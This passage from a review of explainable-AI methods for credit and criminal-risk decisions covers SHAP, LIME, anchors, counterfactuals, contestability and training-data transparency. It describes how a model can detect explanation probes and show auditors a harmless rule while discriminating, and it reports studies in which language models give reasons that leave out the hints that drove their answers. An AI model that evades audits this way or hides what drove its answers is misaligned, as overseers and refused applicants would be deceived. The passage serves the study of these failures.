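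φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In words, reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, note how much the expected score moves when j appears, and average this over every possible order. The contributions, added to the average score, equal her actual score. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive kind adds up exactly, gives nothing to absent inputs, and never lowers an input's share when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

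LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, replaces the model near the applicant with something simpler. It generates many altered versions of her data, runs them through the model, and chooses the simple model g, usually a weighted sum, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures the mismatch between g and f, with π making points near the applicant count most, and Ω penalizes complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. A positive weight on income means that, for people like her, more income tends to raise the score.

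An anchor is a rule, such as "low income", that is enough to settle the decision for nearly everyone it covers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Anchors*, describe these rules as local "sufficient" conditions. The quality of a rule B depends on its precision:

precision(B) = Pr(same decision as hers, given that B holds)

An anchor with a precision of 1 has no exceptions.

### An attribution that adds up and still misleads

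Suppose a bank's model scores applicants only on whether they have a high income and whether they have savings. Applicants with neither score 20, those with one score 30, and those with both score 80. Approval requires a score of at least 45.

An applicant with neither a high income nor savings asks why the bank refused her, and the bank compares her with a baseline applicant who has both and scores 80. SHAP normally averages over many people, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Removing the high income lowers the score to 30, a change of −50, and then removing the savings lowers it to 20, a change of −10. In the opposite order, removing the savings changes the score by −50 and removing the income changes it by −10. Averaging the two orders gives −30 for each missing feature, which together explain the full drop from 80 to 20.

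She would naturally infer that a high income would add 30 points, raising her score to 50 and getting her approved. It would raise her score only to 30, and the bank would refuse her again. The bank calculated the −30 correctly, but it is an average of −50, which applies to people with savings, and −10, which applies to people like her who have none.

The same explanation fits a model in which her inference would be right. If people with only one of the two features scored 50 instead of 30, SHAP would still give −30 for each. She cannot tell from the explanation which model the bank uses.

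*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that the natural reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of parts that each depend on one input. The weighted sum of income, debt and years in a job is additive, but a model in which income counts for more if the applicant has savings is not. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. A plot of SHAP values for patients of different ages seems to show risk rising with age, but for the patient whose prediction is being explained, increasing only the age lowers the predicted risk.

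LIME's answer in the loan example depends on how the developer defines "near". If all four possible applicants count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives a high income 30 points, the same misleading figure as SHAP. If the applicant who differs from her in both respects gets almost no weight, it gives about 10, which is the true effect.

"Low income" is a perfect anchor here because the bank refuses everyone with a low income, whatever their savings. "No savings" is also a perfect anchor. Both explanations are true, but an applicant who hears only one may fix that problem and still be refused because of the other.

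The counterfactual explanation works best because the bank would have to tell the applicant that she needs both a high income and savings. If the bank also guarantees that no smaller change would have been enough, she can conclude that a high income alone would not have been sufficient.

### What applicants read into a counterfactual

A correct counterfactual describes one imaginary applicant at one moment, and a real person rarely becomes exactly that applicant. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed as well as her balance, and she may have saved more than the target. Her plan therefore relies on assumptions that the bank never stated:

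- Monotonicity: going beyond the suggested change does no harm. If $14,000 is enough, so is $16,000.
- Stability of the counterfactual: small changes in other inputs do not undo the approval. In formal terms, there is a box of values around the counterfactual point, and the model approves everyone inside it.
- Stability around the input: the same advice works for people much like her. The model refuses everyone in a box around her present data, and would approve each of them after the same change.

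Many models satisfy these assumptions, but a complex one may not. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can have such a jagged boundary between approval and refusal that having a slightly higher balance or being a year older turns the promised approval back into a refusal, even though the original counterfactual was correct. Günther and colleagues want providers to state on an "explanation card" how far the advice holds.

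### When an explanation rules anything out

In a companion paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examine what, if anything, a person can safely conclude from an explanation. They start with all the models the bank might be using, for example all decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. The applicant's score rules out every tree that would have scored her differently, leaving a set called F-predict. The explanation may rule out more trees, leaving a smaller set called F-explain.

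Now draw a random sample S of other applicants and list every pattern of scores that the trees in each set could give them. An explanation is informative if

Pr(F-explain on S is strictly smaller than F-predict on S) > 0

In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out at least one pattern of scores that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, since learning how the model treats a tiny group of similar people would satisfy it.

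For complex models, the common methods generally do not meet that standard. A decision tree with unlimited depth can assign separate scores to arbitrarily small regions. Someone could therefore start with any tree that gives the applicant the right score, choose a finite sample of other people, and alter the tree only in tiny regions containing none of them until it produced exactly the explanation she received. The sample's scores would not change. Because this works for every such tree and almost every sample, the explanation does not rule out any pattern of scores.

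The same problem applies to SHAP, even though it uses scores from across the whole range of possible applicants. The SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the model's average score and its scores for imaginary people who share at least one exact value with her. If the bank records income to the cent, a random sample is very unlikely to include such a person. Someone could therefore make a deep tree fit her SHAP values without changing anyone else's score in the sample.

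Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and informative once the depth has a limit. The same is true of anchors with exceptions and of counterfactuals that are merely close to the applicant. Perfect anchors and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest are informative even for very complex models, because they establish the decision for a whole region. Everyone closer to the applicant than the nearest counterfactual must get the same decision as she did. In practice, software usually searches for a close counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help.

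These results concern only what can be concluded with certainty. A person who thinks it unlikely that her bank uses an erratic model can still draw probable conclusions, but Günther and colleagues leave such reasoning to future work. Their main theorems also assume inputs that vary continuously. With a few yes-or-no inputs, an explanation can rule out some possibilities. In the two-feature loan example, equal SHAP values show that income alone and savings alone lead to the same score, but they don't tell the applicant what that score is.

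The results are also less damaging for a lender that uses a simple model and tells people it is simple. A statement such as "our decision tree applies at most four tests to each applicant" is system disclosure and doesn't describe any particular applicant, but it can make the explanation of why she was refused informative. This is a reason not to treat individual explanations as a substitute for describing the system.

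### Proving that the refusal was wrong

Even an informative explanation may not help someone challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly and wants to know what to change. An applicant who contests the decision believes she would have repaid the loan and needs evidence that the bank was wrong.

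They define "wrong" by comparing three decisions. The ideal decision depends on whether she would in fact repay. The best decision available from her data, d(x), approves her if people with her true data x have a probability of repaying above the bank's cut-off. The actual decision, d̂(x̃), uses the bank's imperfect model and the data x̃ that it holds on file, which may contain errors. This gives four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

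| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true data justify approval | Wrong data on file; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some person, real or imaginary, with similar data | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
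| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some such person, even if the decision is right | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Explanations reach only the two lower levels, and only with help from human judgement. People usually hope that an explanation will expose a mistake by conflicting with common sense, an idea Freiesleben and colleagues trace to Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. A loan applicant might object that near-identical people should get the same decision, that asking for a larger loan should not improve her chances, or that a certain fact about her is enough to justify approval. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that her rule of thumb is correct and ask what follows.

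They answer that the model has made a mistake somewhere near her, though not necessarily in her case. Suppose applicants lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance that each will repay equals their position. The bank wants to approve people above 0.5, but its model estimates twice the true chance for everyone in the lower half. An applicant at 0.2 is estimated at 0.4 and refused. A counterfactual shows that someone at 0.26 would be estimated at 0.52 and approved. She can rightly complain that two such similar people should get the same decision, but her refusal was correct and the mistake is the other person's approval.

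The researchers found a similar conflict in a set of 1,000 German credit records. A deep decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. A model that rewards someone for asking to borrow more is hard to defend, but the conflict does not show whether the applicant deserved the loan at either amount. The example is also extreme, because the researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

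Anchors have the same limitation. In a second, simpler model of the same data, one anchor covered 83 training records, and the model refused all of them. This rule described the model's behavior perfectly, but the model was wrong about the applicant whose refusal the rule explained, who was recorded as a good credit risk.

These proofs set a demanding standard because they concern what an explanation establishes with certainty. A lender may need less than certainty to review a case, and the loan-amount conflict would be a good reason to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such errors can be a starting point for a challenge, but call them a very weak signal, since most models make mistakes on some cases similar to any given person's.

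### Three kinds of evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by a bank's own standards, should lead it to change its decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make different predictions about the applicant.

Another is incorrect data. If the bank's file on an applicant includes a namesake's court judgment, and the model would approve her without it, the bank should approve her. It could still refuse only if it doubted its own model. To prove the error changed the decision, she needs to see the values on file and run the model on corrected ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. This access would also let the applicant in the two-feature example enter a high income with no savings and see the score of 30.

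The remaining kind is overruling evidence, which consists of relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce earlier drafts of the essay. A borrower might show a signed contract for a better job. Because the model does not use these facts, the person has to argue that the facts change the probability enough to matter, and a human has to judge the argument.

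Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, but the proof works only for a cut-off of 50%, where both kinds of mistake count equally. For example, the bank that refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default would approve a whole group whose members each have a 91% chance of repaying, and be wrong about 9% of them. If new evidence then splits the group into equal halves, with chances of 93% and 89%, the bank refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 48% of the whole group. The evidence still benefits the bank, which set a strict cut-off because a default costs it far more than a lost customer. The proof also assumes that the evidence is available for everyone, whereas applicants will mostly submit facts that help them.

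Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence. On their reading, the right to express one's view lets an applicant submit new facts, and the right to an explanation may include what-if access and information about competing models. They rely partly on the non-binding recital 71, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data. They acknowledge that what-if access could expose trade secrets and that training several models would add to lenders' costs.

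### The limits of the bank's own standards

This framework measures mistakes against the decision maker's own aims. This helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank may listen to someone who shows that it has failed to follow its own policy. But an applicant cannot use the framework to argue that the bank should predict financial hardship instead of default, or that a 10% cut-off is too strict.

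It also assumes the bank wants to find its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that the two sides' interests conflict in many real disputes, and they leave open who would then provide the evidence and mediate. A lender that loses little by turning away a good customer may prefer not to pay for an appeal.

The most serious gap is discrimination, which is deliberately left to the research on fairness. Suppose people from one neighbourhood default more often because lenders have long charged them higher rates. A model that refuses them loans may estimate their risk correctly, so the decision would be right by the bank's standards, but it may still breach discrimination law.

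Explanations of single decisions are poor evidence for that objection too. In the law school experiment, the final counterfactuals for the two black students included a change of race to white, which showed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students, from the same network, mentioned only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race mattered, but the lack of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias.

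### Explanation or justification

If technical explanations rarely show that a decision was wrong, the law could require something else. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that such explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with its transparency duty but the consumer learns nothing she can use. He says developers built explanation methods to improve their models, and cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output.

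Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasoning that supports it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain as she decided. He thinks that lenders who refuse credit should likewise state the facts, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and the reasoning that leads from these to the refusal. He finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of more than the system's logic.

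This would explain things that SHAP and LIME do not, such as why the bank considers a certain kind of data relevant. It would also give the applicant specific claims to dispute. Some of Górski's criticism is weaker since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which already bars lenders from handing over only a formula.

Wachter and colleagues also think that consumers have little use for a model's inner workings, but they conclude that organisations should provide counterfactuals for every automated decision, favourable or not. They want an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future, and they think counterfactuals can do all three without exposing the model or overwhelming the reader. Their case is strongest on getting a better decision, as long as the advice is stable. It is weaker on contesting one, and Freiesleben and colleagues object that the 2017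 paper never establishes when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

A counterfactual can nevertheless expose an error in an applicant's data by accident. If it includes the sentence "your annual income was £30,000", an applicant who earns £50,000 will see the mistake. But the explanation includes only the inputs it changes, so a mistake elsewhere in the file would stay hidden.

Górski's distinction implies that justification has its own weakness. If the reasons a bank gives need not be the ones that produced the decision, the bank can write a respectable justification for almost any refusal. Unlike a judge's reasons, which go to an appeal court, the bank's may be seen only by the applicant. Górski suggests that large language models could draft the justifications, but warns that the models invent facts and would need logical rules to support them. Using them would make persuasive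 reasons easy to produce, whether or not they were the real ones.

A duty to justify would therefore need some check against the model. If a bank says it refused an applicant because of her debts, a supervisor can lower the debts in her file and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the bank has to explain why it gave debt as the reason.

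## Computer experiments on whether explanations match the model

Researchers run experiments to test whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually moved the model's output. A supervisor who lowers a loan applicant's debts and runs the model again is doing a small version of this. Ordinary loan records are of limited use for these tests because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers therefore build models whose workings they know, or introduce a known influence and check whether the explanation includes it. When they can do neither, they compare explanations that ought to match.

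### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the best-known comparison of explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained a neural network on the records of 4,937 American defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high-risk. The network used seven inputs, such as age and number of earlier offences. They explained its predictions with six feature attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly.

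For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit records, which have 20 inputs. It was also at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression, a weighted-sum model like the one in the loan example.

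*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". In the two-feature loan example, a high income was worth 30 points under SHAP and about 10 under a narrowly focused LIME, and both figures were correct for what they measured. But this doesn't help an applicant whose refusal letter ranks the reasons without stating what the ranking measures.

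*XALIGN* (2026), a later study of the German Credit records, found more agreement between the methods. They produced similar patterns for the loan's length, its amount and the state of the applicant's checking account. But two versions of SHAP and LIME did not always agree on whether a particular value counted for or against the applicant. This is worse for her than a disagreement about rank, because she might try to change a fact that was helping her.

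There is no accepted way to choose the best attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), from the credit company Credit Karma, observes that developers usually choose one by convention, not by measured accuracy. It compared five methods on artificial data with known answers and on two real data sets, one about income and one about credit card default. For the real data, it removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. The methods performed similarly, and none was best throughout.

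### One method, several answers

A bank that chooses SHAP can still get different reasons for the same refusal. To calculate what the score would be without an input, SHAP replaces that input with values from a sample of other people, and each run may draw a different sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times for each person while keeping the model and the person's data fixed.

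For one type of neural network with samples of 100 people, the top-ranked input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, a public set of borrower records. The same type of network gave much steadier results on German Credit, where the usual top input ranked first in 96–97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when several inputs contribute almost equally. Explanations could be unstable even for confident predictions.

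More careful sampling reduced the 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the sample with a few typical profiles made the runs agree much better with each other but moved them further from the result of using all the training records, so a bank could repeatedly get about the same inaccurate answer.

Repeating the calculation is practical for individual cases. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once, or roughly ten seconds per prediction. A lender could run SHAP several times for each refused applicant and report only the reasons whose rank stayed the same across runs.

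The choice of model also affects the explanation, even when the decision is the same. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 data sets and compared their SHAP rankings only in cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rankings from two models had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical. The average correlation was 0.68 between models built from decision trees, but 0.42 between those models and logistic regression. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, a tree-based model gave most weight to earlier convictions and logistic regression gave most weight to age.

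Part of that gap may come from the measurement, since the study calculated SHAP differently for the trees and for logistic regression. With LIME, the gap on five of the data sets shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Both explanations can still be faithful when they disagree, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But a bank choosing between equally accurate models is also choosing which reasons its customers will hear, and it could choose the less embarrassing ones.

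### Explanations that hide discrimination

The experiments so far involved an honest provider, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest one could detect when its model is being tested. Both methods alter a real person's data to create invented people, then test the model on them. The alterations often produce unlikely combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and software can learn to recognise them.

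Slack and colleagues built a model from a detector and two rules. The detector classified each record as real or invented. For real people, the model applied a discriminatory rule, which in the COMPAS data rated every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. For invented people, it applied a harmless rule based on a decoy input unrelated to race. The researchers then used LIME and SHAP to explain the model's decisions about people whose records they had kept out of training.

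| Data | Real basis of the decisions | LIME ranked the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranked the real basis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 places | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The version built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions about real people as the openly discriminatory rule, but the version built to fool SHAP matched it in only 75–91% of cases. The version built for LIME did not fool SHAP, so auditors benefit from not announcing which method they will use. They could also ignore explanations and count outcomes. A table of COMPAS ratings by race would have exposed this model immediately, so regulators have good reason to ask for decisions about real people as well as explanations.

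"Fairwashing" means making a model look fairer than it is. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, credit Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2019. In another version, the provider trains a small, readable model to imitate the black box while looking fair, then shows people the imitation. An auditor can check whether the imitation matches the original less well for some groups than for others. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that any imperfect imitation will show some such differences, and that no known method eliminates fairwashing in general.

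Several different changes would often have got an applicant her loan, so a bank can choose the counterfactual explanation that suits it without saying anything false.

### When a language model explains itself

SHAP and LIME calculate their results from the model's behaviour. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead write a reason when someone asks for one, but nothing guarantees that this text reflects what produced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not.

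In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and found signs that the reasoning did not always reflect how the model reached its answer, especially in larger models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the hint test to newer models trained to reason at length and found the same omission, according to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

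Newer results show that a reader who sees only a model's final answer can miss influences mentioned in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. An applicant, who would normally receive only the final answer, would therefore have seen the influence disclosed in only about a third of cases. A deployer that kept the reasoning could have found it in most of them.

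*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, reading a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will do when the facts change. Explanations helped more with a diabetes data set than with moral dilemmas. About 7% of explanations from leading models misled all five predictor models, compared with about 15% for very small models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation had led every predictor to expect otherwise.

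Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the kind of explanation employers give when they reject someone for lacking something. The "candidates" were quiz answers with short profiles, not job applicants. A model picked one answer and named a fact missing from the profile of another. Rastogi then added a sentence with that fact and asked again. As a control, he added an unrelated sentence of similar length.

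For one group of three small models, supplying the named fact raised the odds of a switch to the rejected option 3.6 times as much as the unrelated sentence did, but three other models did not show the effect clearly. An unrelated sentence also had more influence when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned, which suggests that some switches had little to do with the stated reason. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the information, so an applicant could disprove the reason by reading her own file.

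These experiments mostly cover small or older models, and developers of the leading models publish little evidence of this kind. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report faithfulness tests but run them differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### True reasons that leave people refused

Some deployers use a language model only to explain decisions already made under written rules. These explanations are much easier to check, because a computer can work out every reason for a refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) worked out these reasons for seven rule systems, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models.

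In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude it. Google's Gemma-4-12B generated a correct explanation, that the family's assets were over the limit. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. Perfect anchors had the same weakness in the two-feature loan example.

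Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the person refused however they changed the facts cited. The leading models did much better. When a refusal had several possible reasons, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three others gave an explanation that could lead to approval in 92–99% of cases. But when there were four or more independent reasons, most runs with leading or reasoning models fell below 80%.

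The usual quality check misses this problem. When Arunkumar V asked another language model whether the reasons were correct, that model approved nearly every explanation. A strong model could find the failures when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the explaining model to list every rule that caused the refusal also helped. It would be safer still to generate the reasons directly from the rules and use the language model, if at all, only to put them into plain words.

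### Whether some groups get worse explanations

An explanation might also vary with who receives it. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk. The scenarios in each pair differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision and the model had to explain it, so only the explanation could differ.

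Veldanda reports highly significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. But the test uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so almost any variation in wording counts as a disparity. Two names from the same group would probably also have produced different texts, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

The figures that show the direction of each difference are more informative and much less dramatic. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave about one more reason. Explanations for Muslim applicants gave about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christian applicants, although this rests on only 40 pairs. Differences between racial minorities and white applicants were small and not statistically significant. Only four of the 25 directional comparisons reached the usual threshold for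 statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one. These results are a reason to test the models that deployers use, but they don't establish that minorities generally receive worse explanations.

The quality of calculated explanations can also vary between groups of people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, across many combinations of model, data set and quality measure. For every method, explanation quality differed substantially by gender in about half or more of the combinations.

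### Models simple enough to read

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged organisations to avoid these problems by replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which a person can read. She objects that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and that they give no formal guarantee of accountability. A model made of a short list of rules or a small set of weights is its own explanation. The applicant can follow the calculation that led to her refusal, so there is no separate explanation that random sampling could distort or a dishonest bank could falsify.

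Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models make more mistakes, arguing that this is not generally true when each input has a clear meaning. The simple models that roughly matched COMPAS support her argument. But across the 24 data sets that Thackshanaramana B used, logistic regression was right in 79.2% of test cases, while four more complex models were right in 81.8–82.7%. Logistic regression therefore made about 26 to 35 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

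This average is at best a rough guide. The data sets covered physics and text as well as finance and criminal justice, and the models ran on default settings. Logistic regression was the only readable model in the accuracy comparison, and a carefully built set of rules might do better. Complex models can also be inaccurate, as the deep decision tree for the German credit records was. Before choosing an opaque model, a lender can train both kinds on its own records and compare how well they work for its customers.

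For those 26 to 35 people, a small gap in accuracy matters. But errors in a readable model are easier to find and reverse, a benefit the accuracy figures don't measure. However, Slack and colleagues cite research showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because an innocent-looking input such as a postcode can stand in for race.

Rudin's case is weaker for images and free text. Unlike income, a single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so publishing a weight for every pixel would be useless. Explanation methods can also disagree on this kind of data. When Krishna and colleagues compared two gradient methods on photographs, the pixel rankings had almost no correlation (0.001), although LIME and SHAP agreed well (0.90) when they ranked larger regions of the image. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten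 of the top words in the same position.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that language models have ruled out Rudin's option in many areas, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". He proposes using a language model to extract facts from an application, and a Bayesian network, a chart of variables and the probabilities that connect them, to reason from those facts. Experts would design the network in advance, and an applicant could challenge any part of it. Leonelli describes converting free text into the network's variables as an unsolved problem, and a mistake in that step would give the network false facts to reason from.

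His claim is also narrower than it seems. A language model may be the only practical way to read a handwritten letter from a benefit claimant, but it doesn't have to decide whether to grant the benefit. The food, housing and student aid rules that Arunkumar V tested can be written as an ordinary computer program.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network from its internal activity rather than from the reasons it writes. If this worked reliably, a deployer could check a language model's stated reason against the computation behind it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well explanations predict the effect of changing a prompt. For Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, interpretability tools did not improve these predictions over reading the conversation alone, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

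An explanation owed to an individual has to identify which facts in her application affected the decision, and these tools added nothing on a closely related task. A deployer could not yet rely on them to meet a legal duty to explain, and would do better to change the facts in the application and see whether the decision changes. This is a single negative result on a small model, so it does not rule out progress with better tools.

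### From the laboratory to deployed systems

These percentages are not error rates for banks, employers or welfare offices, because researchers mostly trained their own models on a few public data sets, some of them decades old, and several chose settings where failures would be easy to see. Slack and colleagues proved that a lender could disguise a discriminatory model, but they did not show that any lender has done so. Arunkumar V drew refusals at random from all possible combinations of facts, so families who fail several housing rules at once may be much rarer, or more common, among real applicants than in the sample.

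Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, which is the closest this research comes to field evidence. Of the 25, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviews don't show how many customers received a wrong reason as a result. To count them, an investigator would need the deployed model, the explanations its owner sent out, and the data and score behind each decision. The deployer's logs may not include the data or the scores.

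## What training data can and cannot say about one decision

An investigator who cannot get the deployed model or its logs might still get the model's training data. Lawmakers have reason to care about this data, since a model trained on bad past cases can learn bad rules. But the same data can produce many different models, and a refused applicant needs to know about the one used in her case.

### Five levels of data transparency

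Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, classify data transparency by what the provider hands over:

- Dataset information describes the contents, such as the sources, the size, the cleaning, and whether there is personal or copyrighted material.
- Supply chain information describes how the provider obtained the data, including consent, licences, vendors and the people who labelled it.
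- Membership access lets someone ask whether a particular record or document is in the data and get a yes or no.
- Subset access provides part of the data, such as a sample.
- Full access provides everything used in at least one stage of training or testing.

Descriptions of the dataset remain useful even to someone with access to every record. That person could work out most of the dataset information from the records, but not whether the people in them had consented.

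Shen and colleagues then match the goals of transparency with the least disclosure that would serve each one. These are the goals closest to high-risk decisions:

| Goal | Least disclosure needed |
|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include personal information | Dataset and supply chain information |
| Find out whether one's own data are included | Membership access |
| Check that the provider used varied sources and cleaned the data | Dataset and supply chain information |
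| Judge whether to trust predictions about people with one's own profile | Dataset and supply chain information |
| Check that the data represent a population | A large random sample or full access |
| Check that the provider had licences | Supply chain information |

Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between lawmakers' goals and the disclosures that laws require the "specification gap". Under California's AB 2013 and the EU's public summary requirement, developers only have to describe their training data. A credit applicant who wants to know whether his own records are in the data needs membership access, which Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires. Learning that the data include some personal information does not help him, because that is true of nearly every credit model.

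For checks on representativeness, the gap is smaller than they suggest, at least for EU regulators, who will be able to access the data under Article 74 once the high-risk rules start.

The mapping's goals do not include explaining or contesting a single decision. The closest is judging whether to trust predictions about people with one's own profile. A description of the training data could help with that. For example, a 70-year-old could learn from it that the bank's records cover only borrowers under 60. She could not learn from it whether the bank was right to refuse her a loan, and often she could not learn that from the complete data either.

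### One hundred borrowers and two rules

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers:

| Past borrowers | Number | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| High income and savings | 40 | 36 |
| Neither | 40 | 4 |
| High income only | 10 | 5 |
| Savings only | 10 | 5 |

One possible rule approves everyone with a high income. It is right about 82 borrowers: 36 who had both a high income and savings and repaid, 36 who had neither and defaulted, 5 who had only a high income and repaid, and 5 who had only savings and defaulted. A rule that approves everyone with savings is also right about 82, and no rule using only these two facts can do better.

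Now someone with a high income and no savings applies. The income rule would approve her, and the savings rule would refuse her. If the bank refuses her and publishes all 100 records, she still cannot tell which rule it used. The refusal shows that the bank did not use the income rule, but a rule requiring both a high income and savings would also have refused her, and that rule is right about 82 borrowers as well.

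The records do show that only ten past borrowers were like her and that half of them repaid. This is useful in a dispute because it reveals how little evidence the bank had about people in her position.

The rules tie because the example counts every mistake equally. A bank that refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default would have a reason to require both a high income and savings, since only borrowers with both defaulted that rarely. The cut-off would determine the choice of rule, but it is part of system disclosure and does not appear in the training data.

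### How often equally good models disagree

The two rules are an example of predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the organisation switched to a single competing model. For a bank using the income rule in the example, both are 20%, because the other rules disagree with it only about borrowers with one of the two advantages.

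They also proved a limit:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + ε

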